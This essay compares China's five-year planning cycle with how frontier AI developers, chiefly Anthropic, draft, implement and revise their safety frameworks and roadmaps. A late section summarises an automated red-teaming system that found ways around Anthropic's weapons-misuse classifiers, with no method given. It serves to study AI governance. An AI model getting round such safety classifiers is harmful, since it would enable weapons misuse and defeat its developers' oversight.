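# China's five-year planning cycle as a model for revising AI developers' safety plans

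## China's planning cycle and AI developers' safety plans

The Chinese Communist Party and the government set the country's economic and social aims in five-year plans. China adopted its first in 1953. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030, and the National People's Congress, the national legislature, approved it in March 2026. In each planning cycle, officials draft the plan, coordinate it with ministries and provinces, carry it out, evaluate it from around the third year and revise it. By the time they revise it, they are already preparing the next one.

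Safety frameworks are far newer than China's five-year plans. A safety framework is a published document in which a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general AI models, explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

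The developers expect to keep rewriting these documents. OpenAI introduced its first, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as "a living document". Anthropic uses the same phrase in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which went through five versions between February and July 2026. They have good reason to revise, because a new model may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one, and safeguards that worked before may fail against new attacks.

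Yet if a company can change its safety plan whenever it likes, the plan may bind nobody. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company made both decisions itself, which matters even to someone who approves of the November decision.

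Chinese planners have spent decades learning to change a plan midway without giving it up. Whether parts of their cycle could also govern AI developers' safety commitments depends on two kinds of authority. Party leaders have power over the officials who carry out a plan, largely because they control those officials' careers. Power over the leaders who write the plan is much scarcer. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Developers have to be willing to revise a plan well, but a requirement to hold a model back has to come from someone else.

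No published work seems to propose the Chinese cycle as a model for AI companies. The comparison is an inference from two literatures that do not refer to each other.

### From command plan to planning cycle

The first five-year plan followed the Soviet model closely. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) repeats an old description of it as drafted "half in Moscow, half in Beijing". Under this kind of command plan, the state did much of what markets do elsewhere. According to Heilmann and Melton's 2013 article *规划* ("Planning"), planners in the Mao years added up the figures that localities and ministries reported, adjusted the totals to the development goals, and split the result into new quotas for those same bodies. The state also distributed materials directly and controlled investment, credit, prices and foreign trade.

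Such a plan is meant to be a fixed blueprint. Planners settle the content at the start and expect others to carry it out as written. But China's blueprint era involved a good deal of revision, most of it unplanned. National planning stopped for a time after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign of the late 1950s, and officials followed plans only fitfully during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976.

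China's leaders took some fifteen years to dismantle the command plan. From 1984, ministries allocated fewer and fewer resources directly. In 1992 the Party decided to build a "socialist market economy", and in autumn 1993 its Central Committee decided that planning would no longer replace the market. Planners now had to account for market trends in their plans and stop sending direct orders to localities and firms. Zhu Rongji abolished the remaining command targets when he became premier in 1998.

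Naughton (2013), in *The Return of Planning in China*, considers the move away from central planning the most important element of the country's economic transformation in the 1980s and 1990s. He borrows the economist Wu Jinglian's distinction between plans that allocate resources, which are incompatible with a market economy, and plans that coordinate policies toward some result, which are compatible with one. The planning that survived in China was mostly coordination, but Huang (2013), in *Development “Planning” in Present-Day China*, points out that the central government still kept tight control of urban land, finance, energy and transport.

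The official names changed later than the practice. In 2003 the national planning commission, which China had modelled on the Soviet agency Gosplan, became the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that drafts and monitors the plans today. With the eleventh plan, for 2006 to 2010, the word for "plan" in the title changed from *jihua* (计划) to *guihua* (规划). Planning officials had suggested this while drafting the tenth plan, to distinguish their work from orders allocating resources, but the leadership did not agree until the eleventh. Harris dates the switch to 2006, and Heilmann and Melton to 2005. The dates probably differ because the Party issued its proposal for the plan in October 2005 and the legislature approved the Outline, the general plan document, the following March.

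*Guihua* suggests something broader and longer-term than *jihua*, rather like "planning" in "urban planning". Huang looked for a systematic account of how the two words differ and found none, so the new name alone proves little.

Heilmann and Melton rest their case on what officials do after the Outline appears. The Outline is short and general. Ministries and local governments then write sub-plans, which are more detailed plans for one region, sector or level of government, and the resulting documents run to more than a thousand. They keep coming throughout the five years; in the eleventh plan's energy-saving campaign many of the concrete measures arrived two or three years after the start. It therefore makes more sense, Heilmann and Melton argue, to picture the five-year plan as a process of repeated coordination, evaluation and adjustment than as one complete and unified blueprint. In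 the English version of their research, *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, they credit local experiments and mid-course evaluations, among other things, with keeping planners out of the "rigidity traps" of older planned economies. (Party drafters still like the old word. In the preface to the fifteenth plan they call it a "magnificent blueprint".)

Their reconstruction of the eleventh plan shows one full turn of the cycle:

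- July 2003: the State Council, China's cabinet, tells the NDRC to begin drafting.
- 2004: the Party's top leaders settle the main tasks for the next five years.
- February to June 2005: a drafting group of more than fifty people, led by the premier, meets eight times.
- October 2005: the Party's Central Committee approves and publishes its proposal.
- March 2006: the National People's Congress approves the Outline.
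- July 2006: the NDRC holds a national conference on carrying out the plan, and prepares sub-plans.
- Mid-2008: the mid-term evaluation begins. The NDRC publishes its report at the end of the year.
- 2008: the NDRC also receives orders to prepare the next plan, though the financial crisis delays the drafting.
- To 2010: officials go on adjusting policies under the current plan.

Hu Angang, a professor who has taken part in the planning, agrees that the plan has changed from an economic plan into one for governing public affairs. Naughton objects that neither Hu nor Heilmann and Melton define planning clearly, and he asks whether any statement about the future counts as a plan if an official planning agency issues it.

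That objection applies at least as strongly to an AI company. If a developer updates its safety plan every few weeks to match what it is doing, the document only describes its conduct and is no longer a plan. Heilmann and Melton's evidence partly answers the objection. Once the central government has agreed a target with a province and tied it to officials' evaluations, the target stays more or less fixed for the rest of the period. Only a few chosen targets are fixed in this way, and methods still change a great deal. A cycle without any such targets would be open to all of Naughton's objection.

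### What a safety framework contains

A typical safety framework consists of capability thresholds, safeguards, tests, and rules about who decides. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic places one at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, it promises to maintain protections including classifiers that screen for dangerous use, limits on who may bypass those classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

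Other thresholds need more definition. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

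Someone then has to determine whether a model has passed the threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds in-depth reviews. Anthropic now concedes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will be conclusive or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks developers for a strong argument that a system is safe. This gives Anthropic room to learn, but it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the argument.

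At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. The company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from its models, every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with governance powers over the company. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Google DeepMind gives a similar role to internal safety councils.

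Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best-known frameworks in force in late 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

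Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The older frameworks have no close equivalent. One goal was to develop an in-house method for finding ways around Anthropic's weapons safeguards, one that would match everything that outside bounty hunters had found. In February 2026 Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for this goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the goal as complete on 6 October and removed from the Roadmap by 19 October.

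### How the state and the company correspond

The comparison needs a fixed set of counterparts. None of these pairings comes from the sources, and some fit better than others.

| Chinese planning | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Party centre | Company leadership: chief executive and board |
| Ministries and provinces | Teams for security, alignment, safeguards and policy |
| Outline | Safety framework |
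| Sub-plans | Roadmap goals and teams' detailed procedures |
| Mid-term evaluation | Risk Reports and reviews of progress |
| Cadre evaluation (the Party's assessment of officials) | Staff appraisal and promotion |

The second row, which compares a province to a safeguards team, is the loosest match. A Chinese province has its own legislature, its own budget and officials who bargain with Beijing, and much of the cycle exists to manage that bargaining. A safeguards team has far less independence because it answers to a manager, so a company should find it easier to turn its general plan into detailed work. But the team is also badly placed to tell the leadership that a target is wrong.

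In both systems, those who write the plan also evaluate it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress", and the company also decides what to redact from its reports. The NDRC likewise led the drafting of the eleventh plan and then published the evaluation of it. Heilmann and Melton see a useful separation in the Chinese arrangement, because local governments carry out the policies and the centre checks on them, but the centre is still evaluating a plan that it wrote.

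Two differences limit what these comparisons can show. The first is that AI developers plan amid rivals they don't control. Chinese provinces compete with one another, and the fifteenth plan discusses great-power competition, but no rival government issues plans for the same provinces. Anthropic, by contrast, has no authority over OpenAI. Its RSP argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

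So a company with sincere leaders and diligent teams could still abandon a safety goal because of what a competitor did. The planning cycle doesn't address this problem. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. The companies would then be in roughly the same position as China's provinces are now.

The plans also differ in purpose. A Chinese five-year plan mainly promotes development, while a safety plan mainly limits harm. The fifteenth five-year plan focuses on modern industry, technological self-reliance and higher living standards, with a longer-term aim of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035. If growth falls short one year, planners can try to make it up later. Heilmann and Melton describe a system that relies on learning by doing, with messy early stages and later corrections, but an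 AI developer cannot safely use that approach to find out which safeguards stop a biological weapon.

The contrast is only partial, because since 2006 the Chinese plans have also set binding limits on energy use, pollution and the like. These limits are the part of the plans most similar to a safety commitment, and they have had to compete with growth. Huang notes that the Party's evaluations of its officials have favoured output and revenue over environmental control and social equity. An AI developer would have the same problem if it added safety goals to its staff appraisals but kept promoting people for shipping models.

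## Drafting and consultation

China's planners worked on the eleventh plan for two years before they circulated a draft for comment. Heilmann and Melton reconstructed the timeline from press reports and interviews with officials. After receiving its orders in July 2003, the NDRC asked the public and research institutes which topics the plan should cover. The NDRC and the office of the Party's leading group on economic policy then called for 22 research reports. The premier's drafting group began meeting only in February 2005, and the two offices turned its decisions into text.

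In July 2005, the Central Committee's General Office sent the draft of the Party's proposal to more than a hundred bodies inside and outside the Party for comment. Party officials also met non-members that month, and the top leaders toured the provinces in August to hear opinions. The drafters continued to incorporate comments until the Central Committee approved the text in October.

The government then turned the proposal into the more detailed Outline. At the end of October the NDRC appointed a committee of 37 experts, most of them academics, who disagreed about economic policy. Hu Angang, for example, favoured state-led development, while Wu Jinglian wanted the market to do more of the coordinating. The NDRC's planning department says it consulted the committee several times and sought agreement on the plan's main goals. It also invited comments from the public. In February 2006, a month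 before the National People's Congress approved the Outline, the State Council met for five days in a row to discuss the final text and heard from state firms, private firms and farmers.

The experts became involved only after the Party had published its proposal, so they could probably influence how the Outline expressed the plan's aims more than the aims themselves. Provincial leaders had a better chance of shaping the aims, because the NDRC meets them at four regional conferences early in the drafting to agree on the most urgent problems. The press reports little of this bargaining. Li Peng, premier until 1998, met many local leaders in the mid-1990s, but the public learned of these meetings only when he published his diaries after leaving office.

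### Hu's four rounds

The most favourable description of the process comes from Hu (2013), in *The Distinctive Transition of China's Five-Year Plans*. He describes the making of the twelfth plan, for 2011 to 2015, as four rounds of "brainstorming" over more than two years. The planners evaluated the eleventh plan midway, researched the basic thinking for the next one, prepared the Party's proposal and finally wrote the Outline. Each round had the same five steps:

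1. Organisers invite opinions and suggestions from all sides.
2. Drafters sort and compare what they have received, and write a text.
3. They send the text to the relevant parties for comment.
4. Leaders discuss it at one level after another, until the highest level confirms it.
5. Officials circulate the approved text, either to get opinions for decisions lower down or to build agreement on carrying it out.

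This arrangement lets people object early, when changing course is still easy. Someone who thinks the last plan's energy target was badly measured can say so during the evaluation, well before anyone writes a new target.

Hu thinks China may have the most democratic and scientific planning process in the world. By his own account, he has worked on the research, targets and evaluations of three five-year plans since 1999, and he sat on the expert committee in 2005, so he knows the procedure well but is praising work that is partly his own. He also concludes that the outcome of every step reflects consensus, but the procedure doesn't establish that. Leaders make the decision in the fourth step, and a ministry that loses the argument there will hear about the plan again in the fifth, when the remaining question is how to carry it out.

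### Three million comments

The Party asked for public comment much earlier in the drafting of the fifteenth plan. Xinhua's *China invites public opinions on upcoming five-year plan* (2025) announced that people could submit suggestions for a month through state media websites and apps while the Party was still preparing its proposal. They sent more than 3.11 million, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges studying, absorbing netizens' opinions in formulating 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025).

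That number comes from the state, as do all the others about this consultation. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, headed the drafting group himself, and Xi (2025), in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, told the Central Committee that staff had condensed the comments into over 1,500 suggestions. That works out at roughly 2,000 comments for each suggestion. The Party's theoretical journal gives a fuller set of figures in Qiushi's *Understanding the Major Points and Requirements of the Recommendations* (2026):

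| Who commented | What they sent | Reported changes to the text |
|---|---|---|
| The public, May to June 2025 | 3.11 million comments, condensed into over 1,500 suggestions | No separate count |
| Regions, departments and organisations, from 4 August | 2,112 suggestions | 218 changes, based on 452 suggestions |
| Participants in the Central Committee's October meeting | 176 suggestions | No separate count |

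Qiushi also reports that the drafters adopted 21.4% of the feedback. This rate must describe the 2,112 suggestions from bodies that the Party had invited to comment on its draft, because 452 is 21.4% of 2,112. Henan Provincial Government's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025) likewise connects the 218 revisions with those suggestions. Qiushi gives the rate in a paragraph that begins by praising public input, so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of the public's ideas that went into the plan.

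The public may still have had some influence. The online consultation ended about six weeks before the Central Committee issued its draft on 4 August, so the drafters had time to use the 1,500 suggestions. But Xinhua reported Xi's instruction to study and absorb the comments on the day the draft came out, which would be late if the comments were meant to shape it. Mei, a commentator for the state broadcaster CGTN, writes only that the suggestions went into "policy deliberations".

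To show that a comment changed the text, the Party would have to publish the comment and the drafts from before and after it. China does something close to this with some of its laws. *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) includes a chart comparing three drafts of the new planning law with the version adopted in March 2026. In September 2025 the first article still referred to giving play to the plans' guiding role, but by December it referred to strengthening that role. The chart doesn't show who asked for the change. For the five-year plan itself, the Party sent its August draft to selected Party members, the other permitted parties, and prominent people outside them.

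The planning law may improve drafting and consultation. It requires research and expert consultation before drafting and introduces public participation, according to a summary in China Policy's *National Development Planning Law*. China Daily's *Revised natl development planning bill submitted* (2025) reports that legislators also added a clause on uniting "top-level design and public consultation". The law took effect on 12 March 2026, too late to apply to the drafting of the fifteenth plan.

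Changing the text is only one purpose of consultation. Qiushi's *Five-Year Plans* (2025) lists consolidating public support among the others, which the Party could achieve without changing the text.

### How Anthropic drafted version 3

The best-documented case at an AI developer is version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, on which Holden Karnofsky led the work. In 2023 he and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had developed the basic idea of such policies and pitched it to companies, so the original design came partly from outside. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and the next month began pushing for a new version, which Anthropic published a year later. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

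Karnofsky showed previews of the new policy to a number of readers before it was published, and many told him privately that they worried about what message different audiences would take from the changes. Anthropic staff debated whether the new Roadmap would motivate people as strongly as the old commitments had. Anthropic has not disclosed how many outsiders read a preview or what it changed because of their feedback.

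The drafters consulted most carefully on the Roadmap. For each goal, they asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it could be done. They also tried to imagine circumstances in which the company would regret the commitment.

Under earlier versions of its safety plan, Anthropic's staff disagreed for some time about what one of the company's security standards required. Some thought it meant that even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model's weights, while others thought it required much less. The next levels up seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thinks the company could not achieve in the time it was likely to have without stopping or drastically slowing its work. In 2023 he had assumed that companies would push back against targets they couldn't meet. It would have been safer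 to ask the security engineers whether they could meet the targets and record their answer.

Like Hu on the five-year plans, Karnofsky is not neutral about version 3. He argued for the changes and still defends them against critics who think Anthropic gave up too much. But he admits specific mistakes in the earlier design, which makes him a more useful source than someone who reports only consensus. He also concedes that Anthropic set the threshold for compulsory outside review at a higher capability level than he would ideally like, partly because the drafters ran short of time.

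OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable accounts of who drafted their frameworks, what reviewers objected to, and what changed as a result. Their internal review bodies evaluate models, which is a different job from writing the frameworks.

### What a company could copy

Research before drafting is the easiest part of the planning cycle to adopt. A company could ask each team, and a few outsiders, for a short paper on what went wrong under the current framework and which requirements people understood differently. The teams could probably write theirs in two or three weeks alongside their other work.

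Circulating a full draft takes longer. China's planners spent about three months on it in 2005, and a developer that revises as often as Anthropic couldn't do the same every time. But most revisions don't need full consultation. A company could reserve it for changes to its capability thresholds, required safeguards or promises about when to stop, and correct unclear wording without it. A month for comments seems reasonable for a major change, though that is a guess. Version 3 took a year, so an extra month would have made little difference.

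Consultation can still harm safety by delaying urgent changes. Karnofsky believed that the old policy distorted Anthropic's risk assessments every day it stayed in force, because staff knew that certain findings would oblige the company to pause. If he was right, each month of consultation on the replacement prolonged that distortion. A company could reduce this harm by fixing the urgent fault first and consulting on the rest.

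The developer should also choose experts who disagree with each other, as the NDRC did. It should consult them before its leadership has settled the main aims, which the NDRC failed to do. It should then publish the substance of the comments it received and explain why it rejected any important ones, which would take a drafter perhaps a few days. Chinese planners publish a percentage but not the reasons, which would be more useful.

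These practices would help a company find unclear rules and unrealistic deadlines, but they are less useful for judging whether a realistic target is sufficient. The people who will have to do the work know what they can manage by next summer. If the drafters adopt only goals that those people consider achievable, the resulting plan may be feasible but still leave the model dangerous. Someone has to determine separately how much protection the risk requires.

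Consultation also leaves drafters free to choose which comments to act on. The drafters of the fifteenth plan made no change in response to about 1,660 of the 2,112 suggestions they had invited. They may have been right to ignore most of these, since ministries and provinces ask for many things that serve their own interests, but an outsider cannot tell whether the drafters rejected a suggestion on its merits or because it was inconvenient. China's drafters are at least somewhat removed from the lobbying. Heilmann and Melton describe most of them as technocrats with no direct business ties to particular industries or regions, whereas the people who draft an AI company's framework work for the company whose products it would restrict.

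Even if every outside expert had told Anthropic to keep its commitment to pause, its leadership could have read the comments and dropped the commitment anyway. Having to publish its reasons would have made this more embarrassing, and embarrassment has some effect on companies, but only a body with the power to refuse approval could have stopped the company. Even that formal power may not be enough. China's National People's Congress can reject the five-year plan, but it approved the fifteenth by 2,758 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to vote counts collected by Wei (2026).

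## From the general plan to detailed action plans

An Outline is too general for a county official or a steelworks to act on, so officials spend much of the next five years turning it into instructions.

The detailed action plans begin with sub-plans. Heilmann and Melton describe three levels of government (national, provincial, and city or county) and three kinds of plan. An overall plan covers everything in one territory. A special plan covers a theme, such as railways or renewable energy, and usually involves several ministries, with one in the lead. A regional plan covers a group of neighbouring provinces or cities, such as the Yangtze delta. By their rough count, ministries issued more than 160 national special plans under the eleventh five-year plan. Guangdong province had another 51.

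Most sub-plans are still fairly general, so ministries and local governments follow them with decisions, opinions and detailed rules that name who will coordinate, carry out and check the work. Each department then writes a work programme explaining how it will meet its assigned goals. This can take another year or two, so if the legislature approves an Outline in March of the first year, a department may not have its work programme until the third. Part of the delay comes from waiting for evidence, because many of the measures come from local trials. Even among the 160 special plans for the eleventh plan, many did not come out until the second half of the period.

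Planning moves faster in some fields, such as science and technology. *The Chinese Science and Technology Planning Sub-System* (Xiao, Xu and Naughton, 2022) traces well over 400 plans in this field under the thirteenth five-year plan, for 2016 to 2020. When the State Council released the national science plan in July 2016, five provinces had already finished theirs (Fujian was three months early), and another 22 of the 31 followed within six months. The five early provinces can hardly have copied the national text, and Xiao and colleagues warn against treating local plans as mere implementations of central orders. Localities chose different priorities and targets, and they often missed the targets. That may mean that nobody pressed them hard to meet the targets, or that planners are bad at forecasting.

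### The energy-saving campaign

China's energy use surged between 2000 and 2005. In the Outline for the eleventh plan, the government set a target of using 20% less energy per unit of GDP by 2010. The same Outline put expected GDP growth at 7.5% a year, or about 44% over five years. With that growth, China could use about 15% more energy in total and still meet the target (1.44 × 0.8 ≈ 1.15).

The target was binding, and it counted in officials' evaluations. The Outline also named ten major projects, including building standards and the refitting of coal-burning equipment, but it contained no programme for carrying them out. Heilmann and Melton's account shows how the details arrived:

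- 2003: Shandong province tries out contracts with individual firms. Each firm agrees to save energy, and the government covers the firm's costs and tracks its progress.
- 2004: the central government writes Shandong's method into its long-term energy plan.
- March 2006: the Outline sets the 20% target.
- April 2006: central agencies publish a scheme for the thousand firms that use the most energy, with a target for each.
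- September 2006: the State Council publishes a target for every province, after long negotiations.
- November 2006: Guangdong publishes its own programme and divides its target again.
- Early 2007: all of the thousand firms have received their tasks.
- 2007: the NDRC publishes energy standards for new investment projects.
- 2007 to 2008: the government settles how to measure and report energy use.
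- December 2008: Guangdong revises its cities' targets.

The rules for measurement came last or nearly last, though they probably should have come first. For a year or more, firms and officials had targets but no settled way to show whether they were meeting them.

The scheme for a thousand firms worked partly because several agencies issued it together and each had a job to do. The NDRC coordinated the drafting and issued the scheme with the national statistics bureau, the quality inspectorate and the commission that supervises state-owned firms. The statistics bureau, for example, had to build a reporting system. Provincial governments then set up the same combination of offices at their own level, and cities copied the provinces.

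Guangdong used its discretion to go further than Beijing had asked. Only 27 of the scheme's thousand firms were in the province, so it created a provincial version that covered 625 firms at first and 918 by 2008.

By the end of 2008, three years into the plan, China had achieved about a third of the national target, according to research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that Heilmann and Melton cite. The thousand firms had achieved 95% of theirs. The difference suggests that it helps to give a named firm a specific number. It may also suggest that the firms' number was too easy, since they had nearly reached it with two years to spare. (The figures depend on data from below, which critics of the campaign dispute.)

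Heilmann and Melton credit the campaign's success to attention from top leaders and to measures that officials had tested before expanding them. Premier Wen Jiabao kept stressing energy saving even during the financial crisis. They also found that local officials opposed many of the measures, such as closing obsolete factories, and that these failed. They think whole policies can lapse this way at the lower levels in fields where the leadership shows less interest.

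### Bargaining over 20%

In 2006 the NDRC's planning department had 27 staff, and only four of them reviewed local plans. They could not read every plan closely, so they checked whether each one contained the national binding targets, especially the energy target.

Shanghai's plan had a target of 15%. The city argued that its economy consisted largely of high-tech firms that already used little energy, and that a 20% cut was almost impossible. The NDRC insisted on 20%. Shanghai appointed a committee of experts, which concluded that the city could save more. The city then adopted the 20% target and raised its subsidies for firms that installed energy-saving equipment.

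Guangdong had proposed a target of 13%, which its legislature approved a week before the national Outline came out. The province said its firms had adopted efficient technology early, so further savings would be slow and expensive. The appointed experts agreed with the province, but the NDRC and the State Council still pressed for more, and the two sides settled on 16%.

The NDRC's planners regard this sort of compromise as progress, because they used to impose one figure on every province. They have a point, since a province that has already made the easiest savings will find the next ones harder, and the people who run its industries know this better than four officials in Beijing. But the national target of 20% is an average, so if Guangdong saves only 16%, other provinces have to save more than 20% or the country falls short. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the reduction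 Guangdong won with its evidence and how much with its importance to the economy.

The four reviewers got two of China's richest places to revise their plans because they knew exactly what to look for. Anyone could quickly see that a local plan with a 15% target fell short of the national plan's 20%. If the Outline's target for provinces had been to "make ambitious progress on energy efficiency", Shanghai's first draft would have passed.

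### What a pilot can teach

Shandong's contracts are an example of what Chinese officials call going "from point to surface". A ministry publishes guidelines for a trial and assigns it to certain localities or asks for volunteers. The local governments publish their own plans for carrying it out. If the ministry likes the results, it promotes some of the sites as models and may make the policy national. If it doesn't, the trial usually stops spreading, and the ministry rarely cancels it openly.

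Planners often build trials into regional plans. The 2010 plan for the Yangtze delta authorised 25, including one of an environmental tax. Local planners told Heilmann and Melton that such a plan gave them more freedom than national laws did. In return, the central government learns which methods work and adjusts its policies.

Policy trials can give misleading lessons if their sites are unrepresentative. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. Although the NDRC wants trials to use representative sites, in more than 80% of the experiments the sites were economically better off than the places that did not take part. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to political incentives: ministers' patronage affected which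 places they chose, and local politicians with good prospects of promotion behaved differently from those without.

Local governments also tried harder during a trial. Wang and Yang compared spending changes across places and budget categories, and found that governments running an experiment spent almost 5% more in the categories relevant to it. They did not spend this extra money when the policy went national, so ministries watching the trial saw the policy with more funding than it would have after the rollout.

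In principle the central government could correct for all this when it read the results. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at sites that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial. The extra money made the results look better but had nothing to do with the quality of the policy. Officials in Beijing were significantly more likely to adopt those policies nationwide, which would not have happened if they had allowed for the windfall. Once a policy had spread, places that resembled the original sites benefited more from it than other places did.

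These figures come from the 2021 draft. In the published article, Wang and Yang (2025) keep all three conclusions: the sites are unrepresentative, local politicians make efforts that nobody repeats later, and the central government does not fully account for either problem.

None of this proves that Shandong misled anyone. But its government covered local firms' costs, and a poorer province might have gained much less from the same contracts.

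AI developers should expect a similar bias when they test a safeguard. If a company asks for volunteers to work under stricter security, the team that finds this easiest will probably volunteer, and the security staff will give that team a lot of help. The trial will then make the safeguard look easier to adopt than it is. The company would learn more from a team with a product to launch next month, as long as that team gets no more support than other teams will get later.

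### One security promise at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety plans also have layers. The top layer, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists what the company will do about models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. One item is to complete "moonshot" security projects, which explore unusual ways to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.

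The Frontier Safety Roadmap turns this into goals with dates. Anthropic introduced it because work of this kind needs many departments to cooperate, and it hopes that public deadlines will force them to. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old Roadmap entries, makes it possible to follow the moonshot promise through the year:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic promised or reported |
|---|---|
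| 19 February | It will choose and begin one to three projects by 1 April. It names seven candidates, including a small mock-up of an extremely secure research environment. |
| 2 April | It has begun two projects. For the mock-up, it will list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines by 15 May. It will also build a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove which model weights produced an output, by 30 September. |
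| 5 May | It moves the May deadline to 30 September. |
| 19 October | It has "broadly achieved" both projects and removes the goal from the Roadmap. |

The April update most closely matches the Chinese process. Anthropic announced that it had met the goal of launching the projects and had replaced it with more detailed goals for each one. Going from a general goal to a team's project took about six weeks, whereas a Chinese department might need a year or two. A developer needs this speed. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and a work programme that arrived in 2028 would be of little use.

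Anthropic met a second goal in the same update but did not replace it with a new one. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company had promised an internal report on the problem and finished it on 29 March. It then had six weeks to publish a follow-up goal or announce that there would be none. On 5 May it said it would not set one because it was starting a major project on data retention and other internal processes would keep the work moving. Those processes may well do so, but outsiders no longer have a date to hold the company to.

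The teams used their discretion well in some respects. While building the provable inference prototype, they began signing all of the company's internal traffic in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This has already caught one rare, harmless fault. The mock-up may also have changed the company's view of isolation. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, but by October it was planning to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

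The original description of the mock-up included physical security to match the isolated networks. In October Anthropic reported that it had not focused on this, "in favor of other work", but did not say what that work was. It had explained the delay in May better, saying that it had moved people to a broader security goal that it expected to do more good. In October it added the physical security of data centres to that goal, which is due in July 2027.

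By then, however, Anthropic's leadership had already weakened the commitment much more. When the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also demoted a security standard equivalent to RAND Security Level 4, which is meant to stop hostile states from stealing model weights. Williams and Freund explain that this standard is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises moonshot research into stronger security, but its teams could complete every project on time without protecting the weights from a foreign intelligence service. However diligently the security team worked, it could not have reversed the leadership's decision.

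### Completed, reworded and retired

The strongest result among the Roadmap's goals came from the goal of finding ways around Anthropic's own weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company ran its automated system against three generations of its classifiers, using eight questions it had also set for outside bounty hunters. In the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and equalled it once. It needed a day or two, while the humans had taken weeks or months. Using the same questions for both made the test fair, but it covered only biological weapons, and the goal had also mentioned chemical ones.

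The alignment goal is a less encouraging example. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, and it had set itself several tasks to ensure that training followed it. In February it promised to update the public text within 90 days of any relevant internal change. In July it reworded this so that the 90 days start later, when it deploys a model trained on the new text, though it called the change a clarification.

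The alignment goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The company had kept the constitution public and assessed its models against it, but had tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It had also stopped routine checks on samples of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to drop a check, but the less thorough testing is harder to excuse. The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment while the company considers a replacement.

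In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi suspects that Anthropic keeps the Roadmap's goals out of the RSP because it changes them so often. Guangdong also revised its cities' targets midway, so frequent changes are not a fault in themselves. But when Guangdong settled for 16%, the national figure was still 20%, which let everyone see the gap. The RSP doesn't specify how secure the moonshots should make Anthropic, so nobody can tell how far short the company is.

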